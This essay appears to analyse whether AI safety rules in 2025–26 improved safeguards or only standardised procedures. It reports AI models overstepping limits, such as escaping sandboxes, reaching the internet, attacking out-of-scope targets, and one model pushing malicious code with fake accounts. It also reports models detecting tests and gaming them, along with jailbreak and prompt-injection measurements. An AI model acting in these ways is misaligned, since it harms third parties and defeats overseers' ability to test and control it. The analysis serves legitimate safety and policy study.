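Incidents can change a company's practices much faster. About a month after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. In September another research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

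OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them. A central system can now cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Models must also pass one review before moving from research to staff use and another before release.

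OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases. Under the guidelines it published in September, these should cover technical safeguards, how staff run training, and the investigation of misalignment incidents. The last item is an obvious response to the summer, when staff allowed tests to continue after seeing warning signs in May and June.

The incidents explain these changes better than the rules do. OpenAI had been subject to SB 53 since January and to the AI Act's duties since the previous August, and neither had led it to contain its models this tightly. No rule is known to have required a pause, and the company acted after each escape. The prospect of a fine may have made OpenAI more cautious, since the European Commission had gained the power to impose fines on 2 August, 16 days before Heath's report.

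Here too, the practice may come before the rule. OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, and wants structured safety documentation to become compulsory. If legislators agree, they will require everyone to follow practices that one company adopted after its own failure.

### What the rules probably changed

A rule could create a practice, spread it to companies that lag behind, make it public, or make it harder to abandon.

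There is little evidence that the rules led to the invention of new practices, and none of the practices in the chronology began as a government's idea. The rules have, however, produced new documents, such as California's internal-use summaries, and new categories within existing documents. For example, Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in 2025. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the EU code, which includes harmful manipulation as one of its four compulsory risks. The change could lead to new tests for manipulation, and perhaps to better ones.

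The case that the rules caused practices to spread is much stronger, at least for safety frameworks. Three companies had a framework before the Seoul pledge and 12 have one now. Most of the new adopters introduced theirs at the pledge's deadline. SB 53 should help spread frameworks to companies that would otherwise not adopt one. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of the law codifies what the major companies already claim to do, which lets companies compete under the same rules.

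But the laws reach only the largest developers. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, used AI models to score the public documentation of 50 models. They found that xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic met about 80% of the scoring criteria, while most providers fell below 60%. They also counted 947 different section titles, including 97 for sections on how to use the model, in documents for five frontier models and 100 models on Hugging Face. Most developers publish some documentation, but no rule has yet made them publish it in a form that outsiders can easily compare.

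The rules have had mixed results in making information public. AB 2013 led developers to publish new but vague documents about their training data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that SB 53 requires public reports on new models, whereas the comparable EU duties mostly involve disclosure to regulators. SB 53 should therefore do more than the EU rules to inform the public, but less to inform regulators.

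Weight security is a case where public scrutiny, not a law, led some companies to disclose their practices. Eleven of the 16 companies that made the White House pledge scored zero for weight security, based on what they had published by the end of 2024. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the Stanford index disclosed how they prevent theft or unauthorised release of their weights. These included Anthropic and Google, which withhold other information for security reasons. Wan and colleagues report that some companies disclosed this in response to the index. The two groups of companies differ, and the index may have been easier to satisfy, but a specific question with a public score seems to have led to more disclosure than a general pledge.

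The laws' most important effect may turn out to be making practices harder to abandon, although this has had little time to appear. Companies sometimes abandon voluntary practices. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 that included the kinds of behaviour it had trained the model to avoid, but released Llama 4 in 2025 without one. If a large developer released a frontier model in California today without a transparency report, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

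SB 53 requires large developers to keep their frameworks on their websites, but it does much less to protect the content. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, when the law had been in force for almost two months, and the law required only that it publish and justify the change. A large developer can keep weakening its framework in this way as long as it publishes a justification each time.

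## How could technical progress be told apart from procedural convergence?

The rules helped to spread safety frameworks, and they may also have led companies to develop better techniques (the progress hypothesis). Alternatively, companies may only have adopted similar procedures, while their techniques work about as well as before (the convergence hypothesis). Each hypothesis could be true of different practices. Red-teaming might improve, for example, while incident reporting only becomes more uniform.

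### What each hypothesis predicts

We should expect more documents, tests and safety staff under either hypothesis, so counting them can't distinguish the two. The predictions differ in three other ways.

| | Technical progress | Procedural convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Models fail less often on an unchanged test, or testers find a larger share of known faults | Failure and detection rates stay about the same |
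| Content of documents | Measured results for each safeguard, including bad ones, and the changes the company made in response | Similar headings and wording, with few figures that an outsider could compare |
| Research | Companies pay for new methods and drop those that turn out to be worse | Companies mostly pay for staff and consultants who produce what the rules require |

Outcomes are the best evidence, because technical progress means better results on models. Documents are weaker evidence, since a company with excellent safeguards might keep its figures secret, but some kinds of content would help. Stelling and colleagues want companies to pair each measurable sign of risk with a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work. A framework might then require that once a model can help a novice make a pathogen, its safeguards block 99% of attempts to get that help. If the company had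 raised that requirement from 95% and met it, outsiders would have some evidence of progress.

Research budgets are the hardest evidence to interpret because developers also study safety for commercial reasons. Higher spending would support the progress hypothesis only if it went to problems that the rules made more pressing and later produced better results.

### Why organisations grow alike

Sociologists had an explanation for convergence long before these rules existed. In an article from 1983, reprinted as DiMaggio and Powell (2000), *The iron cage revisited*, they describe a paradox in which managers who try rationally to change their organisations make them increasingly similar. They identify three processes:

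- Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same four risk categories as the EU code, for instance.
- Mimetic pressure leads an organisation to copy others, especially when it is unsure what works. Anthropic's early framework gave later companies something to copy.
- Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members take similar training and standards from one employer to the next. Safety researchers who move between developers could have this effect.

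A practice can spread in any of these three ways without working. This description fits AI alignment well, because nobody knows which techniques will control much more capable models, and copying a respected rival is a natural response to that uncertainty. But similarity isn't evidence that a practice doesn't work, since companies would also become alike if they all discovered the same good idea. AI developers have converged only partly, since their safety frameworks still differ widely.

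Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*, argue that organisations tend to build gaps between their formal structure and their actual work. The formal structure earns them legitimacy, and the gap protects that structure from the uncertainties of the work. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) applies this idea to AI. It proposes, as a hypothesis still to be tested, that regulatory pressure multiplies visible structures, such as advisory committees that can't veto anything, without a proportionate increase in control.

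AI developers may find such gaps harder to hide than most organisations do, because anyone can try to jailbreak a released model. Gaps are likely to last longer where outsiders can't check, such as in weight security or decisions to continue a risky training run.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It found that responsible-AI work had become more professional and routine, but staff often lacked the training and organisational support to do it well. This is roughly what the convergence hypothesis predicts. However, 106 of the studies used interviews and only two used controlled experiments, so the research is much better evidence of how staff experience these practices than of whether the practices work.

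### When a procedure passes for compliance

In American civil rights cases, judges have treated a company's procedures as evidence of its conduct. After Congress banned discrimination at work in 1964, employers set up equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and anti-discrimination policies, although the law did not explicitly require any of these. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called them symbolic structures, because they signalled attention to the law whether or not they reduced discrimination.

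Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer that an employer had not discriminated from the mere presence of formal structures such as anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures. They did this most when the employee had little power and when the legal question concerned something nobody could observe directly, such as the employer's motives. Employers had therefore helped to define what counted as compliance with a law meant to restrain them.

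Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) found in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on these structures without examining whether they were adequate. The pattern was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. The structures may not have decided all these cases, since a judge who already believed the employer might have cited its policies as further support.

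Some structures did work. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), which discusses Edelman's book on the subject, raises the question of when symbolic structures might be effective. Part of the answer seems to be whether employers had to answer for results. In research cited by Krieger and colleagues, agreements that held employers to goals and timetables for hiring and promoting women and minorities increased the number of women and minorities in management, whereas diversity training and networking programmes had little effect.

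The parallels with AI are clear. A model's alignment is at least as hard to observe as an employer's motives. Companies invented safety frameworks, and California then made them a legal duty. The EU code's presumption in favour of companies that set up the four oversight roles is a limited form of the judges' inference.

But no court is known to have ruled on whether a developer's framework was adequate, so this remains a warning. Unlike the judges, the AI Office can also test the product itself. When it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, it started from actual break-ins.

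### Do firms act on their plans?

Coglianese and Lazer are more hopeful about letting firms write their own plans for controlling risk, provided the regulator can tell whether firms have planned seriously and followed through. Otherwise, firms may do only enough to appear compliant.

A regulator has less to check when the firm gains from making the change. Massachusetts required factories to plan how they would use fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plans. About 80% of the facilities in one survey carried out at least some of the planned projects anyway. This makes sense if planning helps a firm find changes that save money.

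AI developers also have a commercial reason to fix some faults, because a chatbot that invents facts or insults customers is a bad product. Acting on other findings would cost them far more than they would gain. For example, if a test suggested that a company should delay its best model by six months, the company would bear most of the cost, while the public would get most of the benefit.

A rule can discourage a company from looking for problems. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a firm has a 10% chance of finding a way to save $1 million, so a search is worth $100,000 on average, before the cost of searching. If the search also has a 10% chance of finding a hazard that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to fix, it loses the firm $100,000 on average, and the firm would rather not look. A developer that must follow its own framework could reason similarly about testing for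 dangerous abilities. The EU code partly deals with this by making the tests compulsory.

Food safety is the most instructive precedent because meat and poultry became safer while plants' safety plans were still poor. In 2000–01 the US Department of Agriculture examined 47 plants in depth and found significant violations in 44, nearly all involving an incomplete analysis of hazards. Yet Salmonella had become about 10% to 60% less common than before the rules requiring such plans, depending on the type of meat. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these figures don't control for other causes of the decline.

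Officials knew about the improvement because they had sampled meat before and after the change. The department also combined its planning rules with limits on Salmonella and E. coli. AI regulators can't count catastrophes in the same way, so they need to measure improvement by testing models.

### Why rules might produce progress

A rule can produce progress most directly by demanding a result that nobody can yet achieve. In 1970 the US Congress required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90% within about five years, although they had no proven way to do it. The government postponed the limits several times, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975, and manufacturers eventually met the limits. Congress had not prescribed a device, so manufacturers could look for the best one. Coglianese and Lazer note that a rule that prescribes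 a technology can remove the incentive to find a better one.

For this to work, regulators need a result they can measure easily, as they can with car exhaust. An AI equivalent might require every frontier model to resist 99% of jailbreak attempts in a test the regulator runs. None of the main rules for frontier AI sets a threshold like that.

The EU code's "state of the art" standard rises as research advances, which could keep pushing companies to improve. But a company that invents a demanding new test raises the standard for itself as well as its rivals, so it has a reason to publish the test only if it expects to outperform them on it.

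Progress may also require convergence. If ten companies test their models with different questions and different definitions of failure, nobody can tell which company's safeguards work best. For example, Martino Lena notes that when OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's abilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks it refused. If a model completed 300 of 1,000 dangerous tasks, refused 200 and failed at 500, OpenAI's method would put its ability at 50%, whereas counting refusals as failures would put it at 30%. Both methods are defensible, but it would be a mistake to compare one company's score under the first with another's under the second.

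Martino Lena therefore wants the AI Office to maintain a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements, so that outsiders can compare them. Stelling and colleagues add that when companies are compared, one company's firm commitment makes it harder for the others to argue that it is impractical, and researchers can use the gaps that all companies share to see where methods are missing. Deng and colleagues add that expecting regulation can be enough to push companies to build their capacity for this work.

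These benefits depend on what companies converge on. A shared test helps them learn which safeguards work much more than a shared set of headings does. If they all adopt the same weak test, they may all miss the same faults. Convergence could come years before progress, so a flat failure rate soon after a law takes effect would not refute the progress hypothesis. But defenders of the hypothesis should say how long they expect progress to take, because otherwise no result could count against it.

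### What documents can hide

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use a mathematical model to explain how good documents can accompany weak safeguards. An AI vendor decides how open to be to inspection and how much to do to prevent harm. Its customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. The vendor faces a penalty only when harm occurs and there is enough evidence to act on. Openness costs money and makes that evidence easier to find, so the vendor is exactly as open as it must be to make the sale. Its effort to prevent harm, *e*, is

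*e* = (*F* / *k*) × (*H* + *A*)

up to the point where no harm remains. *F* is the scale of the penalty and *k* is the cost of preventing harm. *H* measures how far the vendor's openness and the customer's monitoring expose it to penalties, and *A* is the strength of independent audits.

In Burnat and Davidson's illustration, the probability of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. When customers find it expensive to switch vendors and there are no audits, the vendor reduces the probability to 37%. Making it easier to switch lowers it to 27%, because customers then have more reason to monitor. Adding strong audits lowers it to zero. The vendor is equally open in all three settings, so someone who saw only its documents could not tell a harmless product from one with a 37% chance of causing harm.

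The formula also shows that harm can fall without better techniques. Bigger penalties or stronger audits reduce harm by making the vendor use more of the methods it already has. Technical progress instead lowers *k*, the cost of achieving the same protection. In the setting with a 37% chance of harm, halving *k* and changing nothing else reduces that chance to about 19%.

### A worked example with invented figures

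Suppose a laboratory has a fixed set of 1,000 requests that any model should refuse. Each year it tests the latest models from ten companies and counts how many of the requests they answer. In 2024, five careful companies have a failure rate of 5% and five careless ones have a failure rate of 35%. A disclosure law then takes effect, and by 2026 the companies' average documentation score has doubled. The table gives three possible results for 2026, using invented figures throughout.

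| | Documentation score | Careful five | Careless five | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 30 | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| 2026, no change | 60 | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| 2026, careless companies catch up | 60 | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| 2026, all companies improve | 60 | 2.5% | 17.5% | 10% |

If failure rates stay flat, better documents did not come with safer behaviour on this test. The techniques may still have improved, because the models of 2026 may be harder to control than those of 2024. The laboratory could check by putting the old safeguards on the new models. If the failure rate rose to 30%, the newer safeguards would be better, and the difficulty of controlling the new models would have hidden the improvement. If it stayed at 20%, the convergence hypothesis would look much stronger.

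The average failure rate could halve even if only the careless companies improved, perhaps by adopting filters that the careful ones already had. In that case, the law would have made the public safer without any technical progress.

If all ten improve, better techniques are a more likely explanation, though the companies might also have spent more on existing ones. They might also have trained their models to refuse almost everything, so the laboratory should check how often the models refuse harmless requests. The result wouldn't show that the law was responsible, since customers' demands or an embarrassing incident could have had the same effect. The evidence for the law's influence would be even weaker if companies outside its reach improved just as much.

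The average failure rate can fall without any model improving if companies with high failure rates stop taking part. For example, if three of the careless companies drop out and no model changes, the average falls from 20% to 13.6%. This is a realistic worry, because the share of companies willing to submit a report to Stanford's transparency index fell sharply in 2025.

The reported failure rate can mislead in either direction. Suppose models now answer only 10% of the original requests, down from 20%, but the laboratory has replaced half of the set with harder requests, of which they answer 40%. The reported failure rate rises to 25%, even though the models have improved on the original requests. If the laboratory instead publishes its original requests, companies can train on them. The failure rate might then fall to 2% while the models still answer 20% of new, equally difficult requests.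 The laboratory therefore needs to keep some requests secret, and to run the old and new versions on the same models whenever it changes the test.

### Four tests for the evidence

Evidence that the rules caused technical progress would have to pass four tests. The first two check whether techniques improved, the third whether the rules caused the improvement, and the fourth whether the improvement matters outside the laboratory.

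1. Someone other than the developer finds a lower failure rate, or a higher rate of detecting known faults, using the same test on old and new models. The test includes material that developers could not train on, and no company can drop out because it expects a bad result.
2. The best safeguards improve as well as the average ones. On the same model and at similar cost, a new safeguard outperforms the old one without refusing more harmless requests.
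3. The improvement is larger where the rules apply. For example, harmful manipulation is one of the EU code's compulsory risks, but discrimination is not. If tests for manipulation began to improve faster than tests for discrimination only after the code came out, that would be some evidence for its influence. It would not be conclusive, because the experts may have chosen manipulation for the code when interest in it was already growing.
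4. Models that do better on the test also behave better in ordinary use and against new kinds of attack. In the food safety case, there was less Salmonella in meat, and recorded illness from seven kinds of bacteria also fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. For AI, the second measurement might be how often deployed models help with forbidden requests or get around their operators' controls, provided that companies look equally hard for such cases each year.

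## Have the required tests and safeguards become more effective?

No published measurement passes all four tests, but several are good enough to show a pattern. Safeguards against misuse have become much harder to defeat in the best-protected models. Tests of model behavior have become less reliable because the newest models often identify the situation as a possible test.

### How long it takes to defeat a safeguard

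The best measurements of safeguards come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023. Its red-teamers look for universal jailbreaks, which override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, and record how much expert time it takes to find one. This measure is more informative than the share of harmful requests a model refuses, because a determined attacker will keep trying until something works.

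UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. Experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer of two models released six months apart. Davies, a researcher at the institute, writes in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

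An outside body made these measurements, and attackers' methods improve over time, so the gain is probably real. But UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and the time needed is rising only for certain models and kinds of request. Davies reports that bypassing safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with freely downloadable weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. These times don't measure whether the stronger models refuse more harmless questions from biologists.

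More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. Davies found that capability benchmark scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance (R² = 0.097). Gains in resistance seem to come from engineering work, which companies must have had some reason to fund.

Binding laws are unlikely to have been the main reason for the measured gains. UK AISI published its results before California's law took effect and more than seven months before the EU could enforce its rules. The companies' voluntary safety frameworks are a more likely reason. These often promise extra safeguards against biological weapons, and the largest measured gain is for that kind of misuse. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all added such safeguards in 2025, had frameworks before governments asked for them in Seoul. They may also simply have worried more about biological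 weapons than about other harmful content.

Progress has been slower against prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model input designed to get around its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues collected developers' own figures for models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The attacks' success rate fell slightly, but attackers who had ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. None of the main rules sets a maximum success rate.

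### Different results under the same rules

In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300.

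All four companies had signed the safety chapter of the EU code, which requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust", but the code had not brought their safeguards up to the same level. FAR.AI published its results four days before the AI Office gained the power to impose fines, so a later test would be better evidence of whether enforcement makes a difference.

FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard for safeguards, consisting only of defences that developers already use in their products. If companies with weaker safeguards adopted these defences, the public would be safer without any new invention. A rule could probably spread existing defences more easily than it could produce new ones, because the regulator could point to a competitor that already has a working defence.

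### Models that leave their sandbox

Developers also need models to stay within limits when no user is trying to misuse them. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment where a model can run code without affecting other systems, and counted how often its models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

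If the models behave the same way outside the test, this is a very large improvement. The timing suggests that the EU's questions about the summer's break-ins did not cause it. The AI Office sent Anthropic those questions in October, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates the Opus 5.5 system card to about six weeks before 9 November, in late September. The break-ins themselves are a likelier cause, although the EU's new power to fine companies may have added to the pressure.

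OpenAI's models did worse over a similar period. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the UK institute tested whether the model would attack targets outside the scope of a cybersecurity exercise. Language models simulated the whole exercise, so Astra could not harm anyone. The testers also turned off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such attacks. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did.

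Anthropic and the UK institute used different tests, so the two companies' rates aren't directly comparable. But both companies had signed the same code, and the rate rose in one company's newer models while it fell in the other's.

### Models that suspect a test

These results are useful only if a model behaves in tests much as it does elsewhere. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models were distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in the tests more often than before. UK AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

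A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic tried to measure how often the suspicion affects what its models do. An investigator reviewed transcripts of the company's automated behaviour tests using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal workings. A judge then scored how far the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that the score passed the threshold in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

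Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these figures, but cheema points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour. A model that recognises a test might behave better in order to pass, or worse because it treats the victims as fictional.

In July 2026, UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world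 harm.

The institute then recreated the test in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its apparent belief that it was in a simulation is therefore a poor excuse for attacking. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

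Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the dispute as being over whether the models were better trained or were aware of being tested. The same question applies to the fall from 39% to 3.1%.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 31 of 1,000 test scenarios, or 3.1%. If suspecting a test doesn't change the model's behavior, we might expect about the same rate in similar situations outside the test. But suppose the model suspected a test in 960 of the scenarios and followed the rule in all of them. It would then have broken the rule in 31 of the other 40, or 77.5%. The overall rate is the same in both cases, so readers could tell the two cases apart only if the company reported separate results for scenarios where the model suspected a test and scenarios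 where it didn't.

Nobody outside Anthropic can do this calculation for Mythos 5.2, because the 3.1% and the 96% come from different tests. One limitation of Anthropic's case for safety, according to its *Risk Report* (August 2026), is that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### What a duty to test can still achieve

A company that runs every test the law requires may therefore learn less from them than it would have a few years ago. Good results are harder to interpret than bad ones, because the model may have behaved well only for the test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

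Models recognising that they are being tested is a smaller problem for tests of capability. A model can't fake knowledge it doesn't have, so if it passes a test of weapons expertise, it has that expertise. It could deliberately fail, but many thresholds in safety frameworks depend on capability, and passing a test is enough to trigger extra safeguards.

The EU code already requires companies to guard against models deliberately underperforming on tests, and to show that test results are a good predictor of how a model behaves outside them. A company whose model recognised most of its tests would struggle to show this. It could run more realistic tests, measure how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, or allow a larger safety margin. The code gives the AI Office a basis for asking which of these the company did. California's law only requires a large developer to summarise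 its assessments and their results, and sets no standard for how well the results must predict behaviour outside the tests.

More testing of the finished model may not help much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests shortly before release could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, adds that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and it wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it has been taking steps to become such an evaluator. Its argument about timing is still convincing, since a law that requires tests at release will miss a model that causes harm before then.

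In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the British government's institute, UK AISI, says that progress in AI has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and offers to help industry develop better ones. It does not seek to impose requirements, but its work could later inform formal standards. If these became accepted as the best available methods, companies that signed the EU code would have to take them into account, because the code requires state-of-the-art testing.

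### Outside reviews of risk reports

Companies increasingly have to explain in writing why they consider their models safe. Anthropic has let the evaluator METR review several of its risk reports, which makes it possible to judge the quality of some of these explanations. METR reviewed a pilot report in October 2025, before any of the three state laws took effect, so those laws did not start the practice.

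The reviews have found faults. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, but the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic also counted one missing response as negative in its summary. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence since the model's release suggested that it couldn't do the research in question.

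Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but its argument was weak. That argument would still have satisfied a law that only required a company to publish a justification.

In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter for dangerous content, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz had been sceptical of such reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this one contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

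Laboratory tests miss problems like the classifier gap, because even a filter that is very hard to defeat in a test has no effect on traffic that never passes through it. The report didn't prevent the gap but did disclose it to the public.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR examined the August report's discussion of AI speeding up AI research. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

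The public and private versions of the August report gave different impressions of the speed-up from AI. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version called it significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

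The public statement was consistent with the figure of 1.97, so a reviewer checking only for false statements might have passed it. But the statement gave readers little idea of how close Anthropic was to the factor of two. On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

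METR could find this only because it had unusual access. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

METR also published a wider study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators say that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, though they could share their main conclusions and disclose that redactions existed. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern, especially if one worries about a race. But Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged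 that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR's other recent reviews needed less redaction. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redaction was important to its conclusions except where noted. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published for METR in October, had no redactions, though Anthropic could have vetoed it. The reviewers had worked only from the company's internal report. This suggests that, at least for Anthropic, reviewers who see more of a company's secrets can reach better conclusions but can show the public less of the evidence.

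A regulator could partly solve this problem. The AI Office can read confidential documents without passing them to Anthropic's competitors, so the company's main reason for redaction wouldn't apply. Mowshowitz similarly wants Congress to see the full METR assessment and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it. The Illinois audits could also help from 2028, since auditors should check whether a company has crossed its own threshold. So far, though, the most informative reviews have been those the company voluntarily let METR do.

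### The security of model weights

When researchers scored companies on the White House commitments, the companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, and outsiders still know little about this protection. More companies now disclose how they prevent theft, and the European Commission asked developers about it in August 2026. But even a detailed description of a company's defences may not show how long they would withstand an attack.

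Weight security has no public measure equivalent to the UK institute's jailbreak times. The EU code at least describes a group of hackers that companies must aim to keep out. A developer could hire a similar group and report whether it reached the weights. No developer is known to have published such a result, perhaps because showing that its defenses had failed would invite real thieves. A developer could instead give the result to the AI Office confidentially.

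The threat to model weights now also includes the models themselves. In its August risk report, Anthropic discusses weight security among the measures for blocking its own misaligned models. This is sensible, since OpenAI's models gained high-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems in the summer. The EU code requires companies to stop models from copying out their own weights, so the written rules cover this threat, but it is unknown whether the defences have improved.

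### Techniques that no rule requires

The main rules require companies to test their models and describe their safeguards, but not to use any particular method of giving a model good values. Developers have continued to work on such methods without being required to. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on a written constitution. The version published in January 2026 explains why the model should act in certain ways instead of only listing principles. It includes an instruction to behave consistently whether or not Claude thinks it is being tested. If training reliably produced this behavior, it would solve much of the testing problem, but the 43% figure suggests that it doesn't yet do so.

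The EU code requires a company to report which principles its model should prioritise. The report could help outsiders notice when the model departs from those principles, but the code doesn't require the company to find a better way of teaching them to the model.

Training on human feedback has also advanced without a rule requiring it. Bengio and colleagues describe 2025 research on correcting misleading patterns in people's ratings and on giving raters tools to spot a model's errors. They also report better algorithms for adversarial training, although attackers routinely find new ways around it. Filtering training data, which the EU code lists only as an option, seems to work better against complex dangers, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text.

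Much of this research is about methods, and it is often uncertain how much they help in real use. If training explains the fall in sandbox violations, that would be the clearest gain in behaviour, and it would have come without any rule that required the training method or set a maximum rate of violations. Developers have good commercial reasons to want fewer violations, because few customers would trust an agent that takes other people's passwords.

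Interpretability is a more mixed case. Companies promised the White House in 2023 to advance research on how models reach their decisions, but none of the main binding rules requires them to use interpretability methods. Anthropic now uses them to check whether a model's good behaviour depends on detecting that it is being tested. Ordinary tests can't easily check this, because a model can detect a test without showing it in its output. The EU code's requirement that results hold outside the test gives other companies a reason to adopt these methods, but there is no evidence yet that any have done so because of it.

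Another way to understand a model is to read the text in which it reasons before acting. Companies often use a second model to monitor this reasoning and block harmful actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK institute, reports that many of the properties that make this oversight possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Under the main rules, companies are expected to watch for models that evade oversight, but they don't have to build models whose reasoning people can still follow. A developer could therefore comply even if its next model were harder to supervise than its last.
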